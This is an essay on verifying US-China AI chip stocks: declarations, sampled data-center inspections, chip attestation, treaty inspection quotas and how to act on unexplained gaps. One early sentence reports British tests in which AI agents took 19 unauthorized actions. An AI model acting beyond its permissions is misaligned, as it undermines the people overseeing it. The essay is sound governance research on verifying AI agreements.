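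But Chinese negotiators may not regard those companies as independent. Taiwan and South Korea both depend on American military support, and Washington could press a company to leave a secret order out of its records. China would have good reason to ask for its own inspectors at the packaging plants and access to the original sales records rather than US government summaries.

### Chinese views on verification

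Several Chinese experts support verification in principle. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University describes British tests in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorized actions. Because these models are American, verification looks like something China would want from the United States as well as something it would have to accept itself. Xiao, Sun and colleagues also argue for cooperation on AI safety in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

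*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant joint work, with twelve Chinese and Western authors. It argues that verification could expand cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. The paper examines how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims and describes three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Chip accounts would fit most naturally under infrastructure. The paper says the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with authorities and industry. It also calls for research on verification tools that both sides can trust. Its position is cautious and does not amount to an offer to open SMIC's factories.

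In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to keep discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Neither step requires either country to reveal its chip stock. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a group of American and Chinese security experts has urged preparations for cases such as an AI system interfering with nuclear command networks.

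Chinese officials have some reason to suspect that the US uses even talks to gather intelligence. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that the US-China AI dialogue gives Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They were arguing for talks to an American audience, but a Chinese security official could read the same argument as a reason to say little.

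Whether either country would give up secrecy in exchange for verification also depends on what it expects from AI. An article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement to declare large training runs on covered chips. It argues that mutual warning is attractive if neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large lead could be decisive, the country that thinks it is ahead has a reason to hide the size of its lead, and the other has a reason to hide how fast it is catching up.

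### Ways to reduce the imbalance

The United States and China can't offer each other equivalent factory visits, because most American chips are made in Taiwan. Exchanging a visit to an Arizona plant for one to an SMIC plant would leave China knowing much less than the United States. In a fairer trade, China would let inspectors count Huawei's Ascend chips as they left the packaging plants, and the United States would arrange the same count for Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and open Nvidia's sales records.

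Counting only finished chips would let SMIC keep its yield and machines secret. But inspectors could not compare the number of wafers with the number of chips, so they might miss a second packaging line. They could start by counting chips and ask for wafer records later, once China had seen whether Washington used the first results against China's suppliers.

An amnesty for smuggled chips would have to protect the people and companies named in the records as well as the chips' owners, and Congress would probably have to write it into law so that the next administration could not cancel it. Hiding the chips' origin would be difficult because the United States has not licensed B200s for China, so a declaration that lists B200s by model would reveal smuggling. China could at first declare one total in H100-equivalents and disclose the models only to the inspectorate, but inspectors would then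 have less to check against sales records.

Governments could make some checks without an international agreement. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ways to confirm the location, user and use of exported chips that governments could introduce in about a year, and suggest that these could later help monitor international agreements. These methods would improve records of chips in Malaysia or Singapore, but not of Ascend chips in China. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data center, verified by both countries, where computers could check sensitive data without showing it to either side. China might agree to have its production records compared there, but not in Washington.

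The United States could also sell China more chips legally. A licensed chip has a known serial number and a named buyer, so it is much easier to count than a smuggled one. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025, too few to replace the black market. Larger sales would make the count of China's chips more accurate but would also give China more computing power.

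In Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict US controls on smuggling, remote access and H200 sales would double America's 2027 lead over the computing power available to Chinese firms, from sixfold to twelvefold. By 2030 the lead could range from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending mainly on how fast China's own production grew. Strict controls would give American negotiators a larger lead at first, but more of China's chip stock would come from its domestic factories, which they know least about.

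## Inspecting declared data centers by sampling

However a state made or bought its chips, inspectors have to confirm that the ones on its register exist and are where it declared them. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If the state has removed many of the chips, a few hundred checks will very probably find at least one missing.

### Why a few hundred checks can be enough

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. An inspector who asks to see one chip at random has a 1 in 100 chance of picking a missing one. After 300 such requests, the chance that none of them was for a missing chip is about 5 percent.

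The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the general formula, which the agency uses for nuclear items:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items declared, d the number missing, b the chance inspectors accept of failing to detect the violation, and n the number of checks, rounded up. If inspectors check n of N chips, each missing chip has a 1 − n/N chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that all d stay out is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

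For a 95 percent chance of detection (b = 0.05), inspectors need 300 checks to detect that 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing. The hypothetical country whose books were 20,000 chips short declared a closing stock of 1,310,000. If 16,000 of those were missing, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, inspectors would need about 245 checks. The stock is thirteen times as large, but the number of checks depends on the share that is missing, which is slightly higher in this case.

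The formula is an approximation, but Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that an exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case that matters for nuclear safeguards.

The number of checks rises steeply when fewer chips are missing. The table is for a declared stock of 1,310,000.

| Chips missing | Checks for 90 percent detection | Checks for 95 percent detection |
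|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 189 | 246 |
| 1,600 | 1,880 | 2,450 |
| 160 | 18,700 | 24,300 |
| 16 | 176,000 | 224,000 |

Under the MIRI draft's training ban, 160 missing chips could be enough for a serious violation, so inspectors would need about a hundred times as many checks as under a 10^26 FLOP limit.

Finding every chip in the sample doesn't prove that none are missing. If 1,000 of the 1,310,000 chips were gone, 246 checks would have only a 17 percent chance of detecting it. An honest state can also fail a check. If 0.2 percent of its entries are wrong, 246 checks have a 39 percent chance of hitting at least one error. Inspectors could then draw a sample of 2,460, in which they would expect about 5 absent chips if the only problem was clerical error, and about 30 if 16,000 chips were gone.

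Inspectors could also do fewer checks and repeat them every quarter. With 57 checks in each round, they would have an even chance of discovering that 16,000 chips were missing after one round, and a 94 percent chance after four. But a cheater who finished the forbidden run in the first 90 days would have escaped detection half the time.

A single sample from the national list tests only the national total, so it requires far fewer checks than testing each site separately to a strict standard. Suppose the 1,310,000 chips are divided equally among 200 data centers, and inspectors want a 95 percent chance of noticing 40 missing chips at any one of them. They would need 473 checks per site, or about 95,000 in all.

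### What the formula assumes

Inspectors must choose chips at random from the whole list after the state has committed to the list. If the state could exempt 2 percent of its chips as too sensitive to show, all 16,000 missing chips could be among the 26,200 exempted.

Inspectors also need access to all the chips at effectively the same time. A state that learned the chosen serial numbers two days ahead could fetch just those chips from a secret site and put them back in their racks. Inspectors should therefore name each chip only once they are in the building and no one can bring chips in.

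Thoroughly checking a few sites is a poor substitute for a national sample. If the 16,000 missing chips all came from three of the 200 data centers, inspectors who visited 20 sites at random would have a 27 percent chance of visiting at least one of the three. They would have to visit 126 sites to raise that chance to 95 percent. Sampling from the national list greatly reduces the number of chips to check, but it reduces travel much less, because inspectors who drew 246 serial numbers at random would still have to visit about 142 sites, usually to look at one or two chips at each.

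The third assumption is that no fake passes the check. If inspectors recognize only half of the fakes they examine, they need about twice as many checks, and if they recognize none, no sample is large enough.

The formula also treats every item as equally important. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, noted that this is generally not quite true of nuclear items, which differ in weight. AI chips differ more, and a cheater would take the most powerful ones. About 7,100 B200s can do the work of 16,000 H100s. If the country had 1 million H100s and 310,000 B200s, inspectors could sample each model separately, checking 188 H100s and 131 B200s. Taking some of each model wouldn't help the cheater, since the chances of escaping detection in the two samples multiply.

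### Absent chips and undeclared chips

Sampling the list can reveal that a declared chip is absent, but not that an undeclared chip is present, because undeclared chips have no entry for inspectors to draw. In the hypothetical country, all 1,310,000 declared chips might be in their racks while the 20,000 unaccounted-for chips are running in the next room.

Inspections under the missile treaties checked for both faults. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* let inspectors confirm that a site held the declared number of items and no others. Baker divides chip inspections the same way. In a "diversion detection inspection", inspectors pick identifiers from the list and the operator produces the chips. In an "undeclared item inspection", they count the chips in the server rooms, read the identifiers of some of them, and look for chips in parts of the building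 that supposedly have none.

Inspectors could practically count servers even at this scale. At eight chips per server, 1,310,000 chips fill about 164,000 servers. If an inspector took ten seconds per server, counting the servers at one of the 200 sites would take a little over two hours. Opening every server to check that it contained eight chips would take far longer, so inspectors would open only a sample.

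Inspectors can also choose racks at random and check whether the serial numbers they find there are on the register. By the same formula, if 1 percent of the chips in the racks are not on the register, 300 random picks have a 95 percent chance of including one. But this works only in rooms that inspectors know about. Baker proposes comparing the building with its design, and using cameras, microphones and satellites to detect the construction of hidden rooms. An operator might also move undeclared chips out of one hall while inspectors count the chips in another, so Baker wants inspectors at the exits to check whatever leaves a room they have not yet searched.

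A third type, the "tampering detection inspection", checks whether chips still have the features the agreement requires. Inspectors could do it during the same visit, using the same sampled chips.

### A visit from notice to report

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a useful model for the inspection timetable. Under its inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors flew to an agreed city and only then named the site. The host had to get them to the site within nine hours. After up to an hour of briefings, a team of at most ten had 24 hours to inspect, or 32 if the host agreed. At least two members had to speak the host's language, and the team could split into groups of two or more.

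Nine hours is enough time to move a few truckloads of servers. The parties could shorten that window for chips by keeping inspectors permanently in the country. They should also freeze movements from the moment the inspectors name the site, using satellites or cameras to monitor the gates. The IAEA uses the term "freeze" for isolating nuclear material with seals or surveillance until someone can measure it. At a data center, inspectors could seal the doors of halls they had not yet reached. The chips inside could keep running, because the freeze only bars moving them.

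An operator can still explain a missing chip by saying that it left yesterday. To address this, Baker proposes a minimum holding period. Data centers and warehouses would have to keep each chip for a set time before shipping it on, so that some chips are always available for inspection. With a ten-day period, for example, a chip logged as arriving on Monday should still be there on Friday. If the transfer log shows that a chip has properly left, inspectors can ask to see it at its destination.

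Avellar and Grunewald describe an on-site inspection for enforcing American export controls, and most of its steps would suit a treaty. The operator first hands over its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will guide the visit. On arrival, inspectors confirm that their guides are the staff named. They then choose chips at random, go to the racks and compare the serial numbers with the inventory.

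INF inspectors could look inside any structure or container large enough to hold a banned missile or its equipment. That rule kept them out of small spaces, such as offices and desks. A similar rule based on the size of a chip would protect almost nothing in a data center, since a chip fits in a drawer. The parties could base access on the size of a server instead, which would let inspectors into most storerooms but not into drawers. An operator could still hide a few loose chips in those drawers, but not a working cluster.

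Two governments have to accept the records of the visit, and they may later disagree about it. Under the INF protocol, the host took photographs at the inspectors' request with the inspectors' instant cameras, and each side kept a print. Someone from each side signed every measurement. If the inspectors still had doubts about an object, the host photographed it and the inspectors noted the question in their report, which they had to complete at the site within four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would add the time and location to each photograph and list the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies and the operator's explanations.

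Seals can shorten the next visit. Once inspectors have checked a rack, they can close it with a seal that logs each opening, and check the seal instead of the chips next time. This would work only if technicians rarely opened the racks. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, technicians would open about one in seven racks of 32 chips each year to replace a GPU. They would open others to fix faulty cables and power supplies, so inspectors would still have to recheck some racks.

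### Testing that a chip is genuine

American prosecutors allege that smugglers set out thousands of non-working replica servers to mislead inspectors (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Inspectors who only read labels would not detect such replicas.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to examine labels for signs of tampering and test that the equipment works. A powered-on chip can provide stronger evidence of its identity through "attestation". The inspector sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware. A replica without the key can't produce the signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out, however, that anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in the chip's place. A state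 that designs its own chips might not need to extract the keys, because it could keep copies.

A timed calculation is harder to fake. Eight H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 dense 8-bit operations per second, so a task of 10^18 operations should take them a little over a minute. Eight weaker chips would take longer. Inspectors would first have to unplug the server's network cables so that it couldn't pass the task to better chips elsewhere. The operator would have to move any customer's work off the server beforehand and might insist on reading the test program.

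| Check | What could still pass |
|---|---|
| Read the serial number | A replica with a copied label |
| Open the server and inspect the parts | A broken chip, or a good imitation |
| Attestation | A device that has the chip's secret key |
| Timed calculation with the network unplugged | Another chip that is as fast |

The last two checks work best together. To pass both, a chip must hold the right key and be as fast as the declared model, and a cheater gains little by hiding one H100 and leaving another in its place.

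All 246 checks have to be thorough, because if the cheater has left a replica for every missing chip, reading labels would reveal nothing. The IAEA faces a milder version of this problem. It distinguishes between a "gross defect", in which most of an item's material is gone, a "partial defect", and a "bias defect", in which only a small fraction is gone, and it divides its sample among methods that can detect each. Rough equivalents would be a server missing all its chips, one missing four of eight, and one missing a single chip.

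### Checking chips without a visit

Avellar and Grunewald also describe "random return requests", in which an owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship a chosen chip to an American embassy or a similar office. Inspectors don't have to travel, and a laboratory can examine the chip. At a replacement rate of 0.45 percent, a country with 1,310,000 chips already replaces about 5,900 a year, so sending in 246 would add little. A return shows only that the chip was probably in the country. That is useful for detecting smuggling abroad but much less useful for detecting a secret site at home, because the state could retrieve the chip, send it in and put it back to work a week later.

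Attestation over a network would make simultaneous checks easier. An inspectorate could send challenges to chips at all 200 sites within the same minute and measure how long each took to reply. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of servers to send these challenges would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A chip in a hidden building a few kilometers from its declared site would probably still pass, and one that is switched off can't reply at all. Inspectors could also check sites by live video, but an operator could replace the feed with AI-generated footage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having inspectors make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack, but they still rate video below a visit.

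### Visits, staff and lost computing time

Baker estimated that chip inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less, based partly on the number of visits. Baker also compared the number of items inspectors examine, and estimated that the IAEA checks about 140,000 items and 25,000 seals a year. For chips, Baker assumed a world stock of 2.5 billion, far more than exist today, and a violation that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. Inspectors would then need to make 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the violation.

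Finally, Baker compared lost output, putting the cost of interrupting nuclear plants for inspections at about 0.002 percent of the world economy and the cost of interrupting data centers at 0.006 percent. Baker made the second estimate deliberately pessimistic by assuming that each check idles 100 chips for a day and that AI chips produce all of the world's output. It excludes chip factories, where Baker warns that stopping production could cost much more.

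On the same assumption of 100 idle chips per check, a round of 246 checks would use 0.005 percent of the hypothetical country's yearly computing time. A round of 24,300 checks, to find 160 missing chips, would use up to 0.5 percent, or up to 2 percent if repeated every quarter. Unplugging a single server for an hour would take far less computing time, but it could halt a training run that uses thousands of servers in sync. Such runs often stop anyway, as Meta's Llama 3 run did about once every three hours, so inspectors could keep a camera on the rack and test their chips at the next failure.

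The number of visits depends on which data centers the agreement covers. Visiting each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts every 90 days would take 1,300 to 5,300 visits a year, though not all of these data centers have AI chips. The 86 sites on Epoch AI's list have about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the remaining sites were the same average size, there would be about 200 in all, and visiting them quarterly would take about 800 visits a year. The remaining sites are probably smaller, so the true number is probably higher. For comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

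All these figures are close to what the IAEA already manages. But quarterly visits to all 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts would take 40,000 to 120,000 trips a year. Inspectors would instead have to visit a random sample of small sites, rely on remote checks, or persuade the parties to move small clusters into larger buildings.

Inspecting a data center should also take fewer people than inspecting a nuclear facility. Baker quotes an IAEA estimate that a full inventory at a large nuclear facility can take ten inspectors 7 to 14 days. At a data center with 6,550 chips, four inspectors could probably count the servers and test two or three chips in a day. If travel took two more days, a round of 142 visits would take about 1,700 inspector-days. Four rounds a year would require about 45 inspectors if each spent 150 days in the field.

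Visiting all 142 sites on the same day, with only two inspectors at each, would take 284 inspectors for one country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 for the whole world. An inspectorate of realistic size would therefore have to spread its visits over weeks and use seals, cameras and attestation to stop chips from being moved between visits.

Scher and colleagues propose continuous monitoring with permanent cameras and resident inspectors, which would make it much harder to remove chips between counts. But keeping one inspector on duty at all hours takes about five people, so 200 sites would need about 1,000. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose a system based mainly on continuous monitoring, but most of it would be remote, with visits to the most important sites and wherever the data looked wrong. They found that international inspectorates use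 remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. In 95 percent of the bilateral cases they studied, the two sides carried out the inspections themselves, so an agreement between only the United States and China would probably start with less remote equipment and more visits.

### Inspection quotas in the missile treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited how often each could inspect the other. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the INF Treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the five after that. The later treaties on long-range weapons, START I and New START, set fixed quotas.

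| Treaty | Short-notice inspections a year | Sites to cover | Inspections per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 28 | 70 | 0.4 |
| New START | 18 | 35 | 0.5 |

The drop from 28 inspections a year under START I to 18 under New START was smaller than it looks. New START gave each side ten "Type One" inspections a year at sites with deployed weapons and eight "Type Two" inspections at sites without them, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that each Type One visit combined two kinds of START I inspection, one to check the declared data and one to check the warheads on a missile. If each Type One visit is counted as two inspections, the 18 visits were equivalent to 28 under START I, at half as many sites.

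The quotas also excluded some kinds of visit. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, American inspectors carried out 335 inspections in the treaty's first seven years and Russian inspectors carried out 243. These totals average about 48 and 35 a year, well above the quota of 28, probably because they include planned visits. The first year of a treaty is especially busy. The encyclopedia article *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* counts more than 230 inspections in that treaty's first year, when the new American inspection agency had about 40 staff. The agency later grew to 250 staff as other treaties added work. A chip inspectorate should expect a similar rush after the baseline declarations.

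Inspection quotas as low as START's would not be enough for chips. If 16,000 chips were missing from three of 200 data centers, 28 random visits in a year would have a 37 percent chance of reaching at least one of the three, and 18 visits would have a 25 percent chance. The missile treaties could rely on so few inspections because satellites also counted silos and submarines, but no satellite can count chips in a rack.

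Host governments will still want a limit on inspections, because every visit disrupts work and could be a cover for spying. The parties could make a moderate quota more effective by concentrating the chips at fewer sites. If the country kept its 1,310,000 chips at 50 sites instead of 200, all 16,000 missing chips could come from a single site. Inspectors would need to visit 48 of the 50 sites to have a 95 percent chance of reaching that one, but this is still far fewer than the 126 visits they would need with 200 sites. The parties could also exclude remote checks and seal tests from the quota, so that inspectors could save their visits for sites where those checks had failed.

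## Acting on a gap in the accounts when trust is low

Even careful inspections will sometimes leave a gap that nobody can explain, as in the example country whose accounts were 20,000 chips short, with a standard error of 10,000. The other parties then have to decide whether the gap reflects bad bookkeeping or a violation, probably before anyone knows where the chips went, and governments that distrust each other will interpret the same gap differently.

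### Where to set the alarm

An alarm level is the size of gap at which inspectors must open an inquiry. If an honest state's books contain only chance errors, its gap will exceed 1.65 standard errors about 5 percent of the time. In the example, an alarm level of 1.65 standard errors is 16,500 chips, so the gap of 20,000 triggers an inquiry. It would not if the level were three standard errors, or 30,000 chips.

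The table assumes that the parties close the books every quarter with the same error each time. The last column gives the chance of an alarm in the quarter when a state removes 16,000 H100s, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days.

| Alarm level | False alarms per quarter | At least one in four quarters | Chance of catching 16,000 missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,500 (1.65 standard errors) | 5% | 19% | 48% |
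| 20,000 (2 standard errors) | 2.3% | 9% | 34% |
| 30,000 (3 standard errors) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 8% |

None of these levels is attractive. The lowest would lead to a false accusation against an honest state about once every five years and still miss half the thefts that matter. With ten parties, it would lead to about two false accusations a year.

The 19 percent figure is calculated as if the quarters were independent, but one quarter's closing stock is the next quarter's opening stock, so an undercount of that stock makes the first gap too large and the next one too small. Inspectors could wait to see whether a gap reverses, but 90 days is long enough to finish the forbidden run, so reducing the error is better. With the standard error of 6,000 that comes from counting finished chips, an alarm with the same 5 percent false alarm rate would catch 85 percent of such removals. To catch 95 percent,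 inspectors would need to get the standard error below about 4,900.

This choice is political, although statistics can describe it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from seismology. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Negotiators of a chip agreement could deadlock in the same way over whether to set the threshold at 1.65 or three standard errors.

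### How suspicion changes the meaning of a gap

A gap of 20,000 is about 7.4 times as likely if 20,000 chips really are missing as it would be if none were. Bayes' rule says how far that should move someone's opinion:

Odds of cheating after the gap = odds before × 7.4

A government that initially put the probability of cheating at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, should now put it at about 45 percent. The table gives the updated probability for other initial estimates, and for two possible outcomes of a recount that replaces the first balance and has a standard error of 6,000.

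| Suspicion beforehand | After the gap of 20,000 | If the recount finds 20,000 missing | If the recount finds 5,000 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 72% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 45% | 97% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.6% | 6% |

After the first balance, a trusting government and a suspicious one can both reason correctly and still disagree completely about whether to act. A good recount brings their views much closer together, whatever the result.

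The example overstates the evidence a gap provides, because it assumes that cheaters don't falsify their records, which a capable cheater would do. If half of all cheaters could make their gap look like an honest state's, the factor of 7.4 would fall to 4.2, and a 10 percent suspicion would rise only to 32 percent.

### From recount to response

Inspectors should start with the largest source of error, which in the example is factory output, and then trace the shipments that were in transit when the accounts closed. The state then gets a chance to explain the gap. It might show that a cloud company threw away 12,000 dead chips without certificates, leaving 8,000 unaccounted for. If the explanation fails, inspectors ask to visit sites outside the routine schedule. If the state refuses, or the visit finds something, the case goes to a political body that can order a response.

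The nuclear and missile treaties handled these stages differently, and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues borrows from both.

| Stage | IAEA | US–Russian missile treaties | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Talks between the agency and the state | Private talks in a joint commission | Acknowledgment within 36 hours, clarification within 5 days |
| Extra inspection | Special inspection, which a state can in practice refuse | Visits within a fixed quota | Challenge inspection, if both the United States and China agree |
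| Finding of a violation | Vote of the Board of Governors | Each government decides for itself | Consensus of the Executive Council |
| Response | Referral to the UN Security Council | Countermeasures or withdrawal | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions or force |

The IAEA's sequence worked as designed in North Korea until it had to be enforced. After North Korea refused the special inspection in 1993, the board referred the case to the Security Council, which urged the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. Scher and colleagues note that the council imposed sanctions in 2006, after a nuclear test, but that these failed to stop the program.

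The joint commissions had no neutral party to settle disputes. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that appeared to break the treaty limiting missile defenses. Although the radar was visible from space, the Soviet Union denied the violation until 1989. Those six years are about 24 times the length of a 90-day training run. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in 2023 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*), and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, 2026).

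Governments may also choose not to act on the evidence they have. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that the US government usually avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process. A rule requiring an inquiry whenever the gap reaches a set size would help a little, since no official would have to decide to accuse anyone.

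The MIRI draft's deadlines are much shorter than those of earlier agreements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state ten days to clarify a concern. But they are still long compared with the time needed to exceed the draft's own training limit. At 40 percent utilization, 20,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 18 hours, half the time the accused state has just to acknowledge the question. With a limit that low, the inquiry can establish what happened and stop the next run, but it can't prevent the first.

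### Who could judge a great power

The MIRI draft's Executive Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China can each block a challenge inspection on their own territory, a finding that they broke the agreement, and any penalty. France would not be able to block these decisions in its own case.

The draft does let the other power act. A party with credible evidence of a dangerous violation may take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and airstrikes, without the council's approval. Unless time is short, it should first try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The council reviews the action afterward, but a council that needs consensus couldn't condemn one of its own members. So between two great powers, a single veto can end the formal procedure, leaving only pressure or force. A 20,000-chip gap is a poor basis for either when one side puts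 the chance of cheating at 7 percent and the other at 88 percent.

Letting each power use a few of the 20 challenge inspections that the MIRI draft allows in each country per year without a vote would fix part of this problem, because it would remove the veto where it does most harm. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. That rule needs a larger council, but the missile treaties gave each of two rivals the right to a fixed number of inspections without anyone's permission.

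No comparable fix exists for punishment. Both countries have a veto in the Security Council too, and an international court could hear the case only if they consented. It would make sense to separate fact-finding from the decision about how to respond. A technical body could publish a report, which no member could suppress, giving the gap, its standard error and the explanations it had tested. The United States and China would each still judge the other, but allies, investors and neutral governments could see whether the judgment fitted the evidence.

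Responses should also start small. Daley suggests graduated consequences such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. A matching right, under which one side may unseal 20,000 chips if the other can't account for 20,000, would suit an agreement meant to preserve a balance of power. It would be a bad idea in an agreement meant to prevent dangerous AI, because it responds to a possible violation by permitting another.

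Scher and colleagues mention a harsher way to deter withdrawal, which is to give each country a kill switch that can permanently shut off the other's clusters. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also be used as weapons, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through them. Their caution seems right, given how common false alarms are in the table.

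### When openness invites attack

States might refuse adequate inspections even if they intend to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the access that reveals cheating also reveals things an enemy could use in a war. They say fear of cheating alone can't explain why agreements are scarce, because arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreeing to limits, and one side can always prove its compliance by opening its territory.

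In their model, one state could secretly arm and the other monitors it. The first state will keep its promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' joint gain from keeping the deal, G is how much better off the cheater would be once armed than if caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from being found out, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

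Better monitoring raises τ and makes cheating less attractive, so deterring cheating requires a minimum τ. But openness also improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict. Above some maximum τ, that state would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection scheme will satisfy both sides.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered large warships, which governments could count through espionage without inspections. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Iraq case shows the risk of treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, a rule Baker and colleagues mention. The rule is hard to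 do without, since otherwise every cheater would refuse, but in Iraq it led to the wrong conclusion.

For chips, the problem is mild at a commercial data center whose location is already public and severe at a military one. It is also worse for China, where outsiders know less to begin with. The MIRI draft calls for gathering chips where others could disable them after a breakout, which would look like a target list to a military planner in either country.

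In the model, monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Chip accounts will produce both kinds of error. If every alarm ended the agreement, and each of two honest parties had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each quarter, the agreement would last only about two and a half years on average.

Daley argues that better monitoring of AI can make an agreement harder to reach. An inspectorate with good AI tools can find more violations in the same data, but it can also infer more secrets. For instance, a series of 90-day registers would show how fast a country can expand its computing power and how reliable its chips are. Combined with satellite images and hiring records, the registers might show when a laboratory was preparing a new model. The monitored state also has to worry about what future systems could extract from stored data. It therefore hands over less, which leaves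 more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement at home then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

This mechanism is plausible, but no AI agreement exists to test it. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley concedes that nobody has shown this to be possible against a hostile government.

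### Replies from the verification researchers

Baker concluded from the nuclear record that preparation could reduce the problems of verifying AI agreements to a level that states have managed before. The preparation consists of developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information, and building an incomplete verification system early so that governments can close its gaps quickly once they want an agreement.

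*Verification for International AI Governance*, from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, reaches a similar view from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries and spy agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty must cover. It concludes that states can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Some of the methods it describes would directly help with chip accounts. Cameras, accelerometers and tamper-evident enclosures could show, without revealing what the hardware was computing, that nobody had moved or opened it.

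*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a working example of privacy-preserving checks. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code, then ran it on private data from more than one organization without any of them showing its data to the others. The checks relied on "confidential computing", a commercial technology that keeps data secret while a chip processes it. Harack thinks this is good enough to protect commercial secrets but warns against relying on it if a country like the United States or China tries hard to break it.

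These replies answer Daley's argument better than Coe and Vaynman's. Software can limit what the inspectorate learns from two lists of serial numbers by comparing them and reporting only the mismatches, but it can't stop inspectors from seeing the building they have to walk through. That hardly matters for commercial data centers, but for classified ones the parties would probably have to accept either a small declared allowance that nobody inspects or a lower standard of proof.

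### How much trust the accounts need

Real chip accounts require some trust between the parties, although perfect monitoring would in theory make trust unnecessary because each side would see any cheating at once. Each party has to believe that the other will not use the register to plan an attack or catch smugglers, and that it will wait for a recount before retaliating. Both also have to want to keep the agreement more than they want an excuse to leave it.

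Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a fragile political choice. An unverified chip declaration would be about as fragile, but it would give intelligence services a claim to test.

Accurate accounts can also build trust, but slowly. A government might start the year thinking there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will remove 16,000 chips by the end of it. With the example's error of 10,000, the government should lower that estimate to about 35 percent after four quarters without an alarm. With an error of 4,900, it could lower the estimate to 5 percent. Its suspicion that chips were left out of the first declaration would not change.

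### Steps before a treaty

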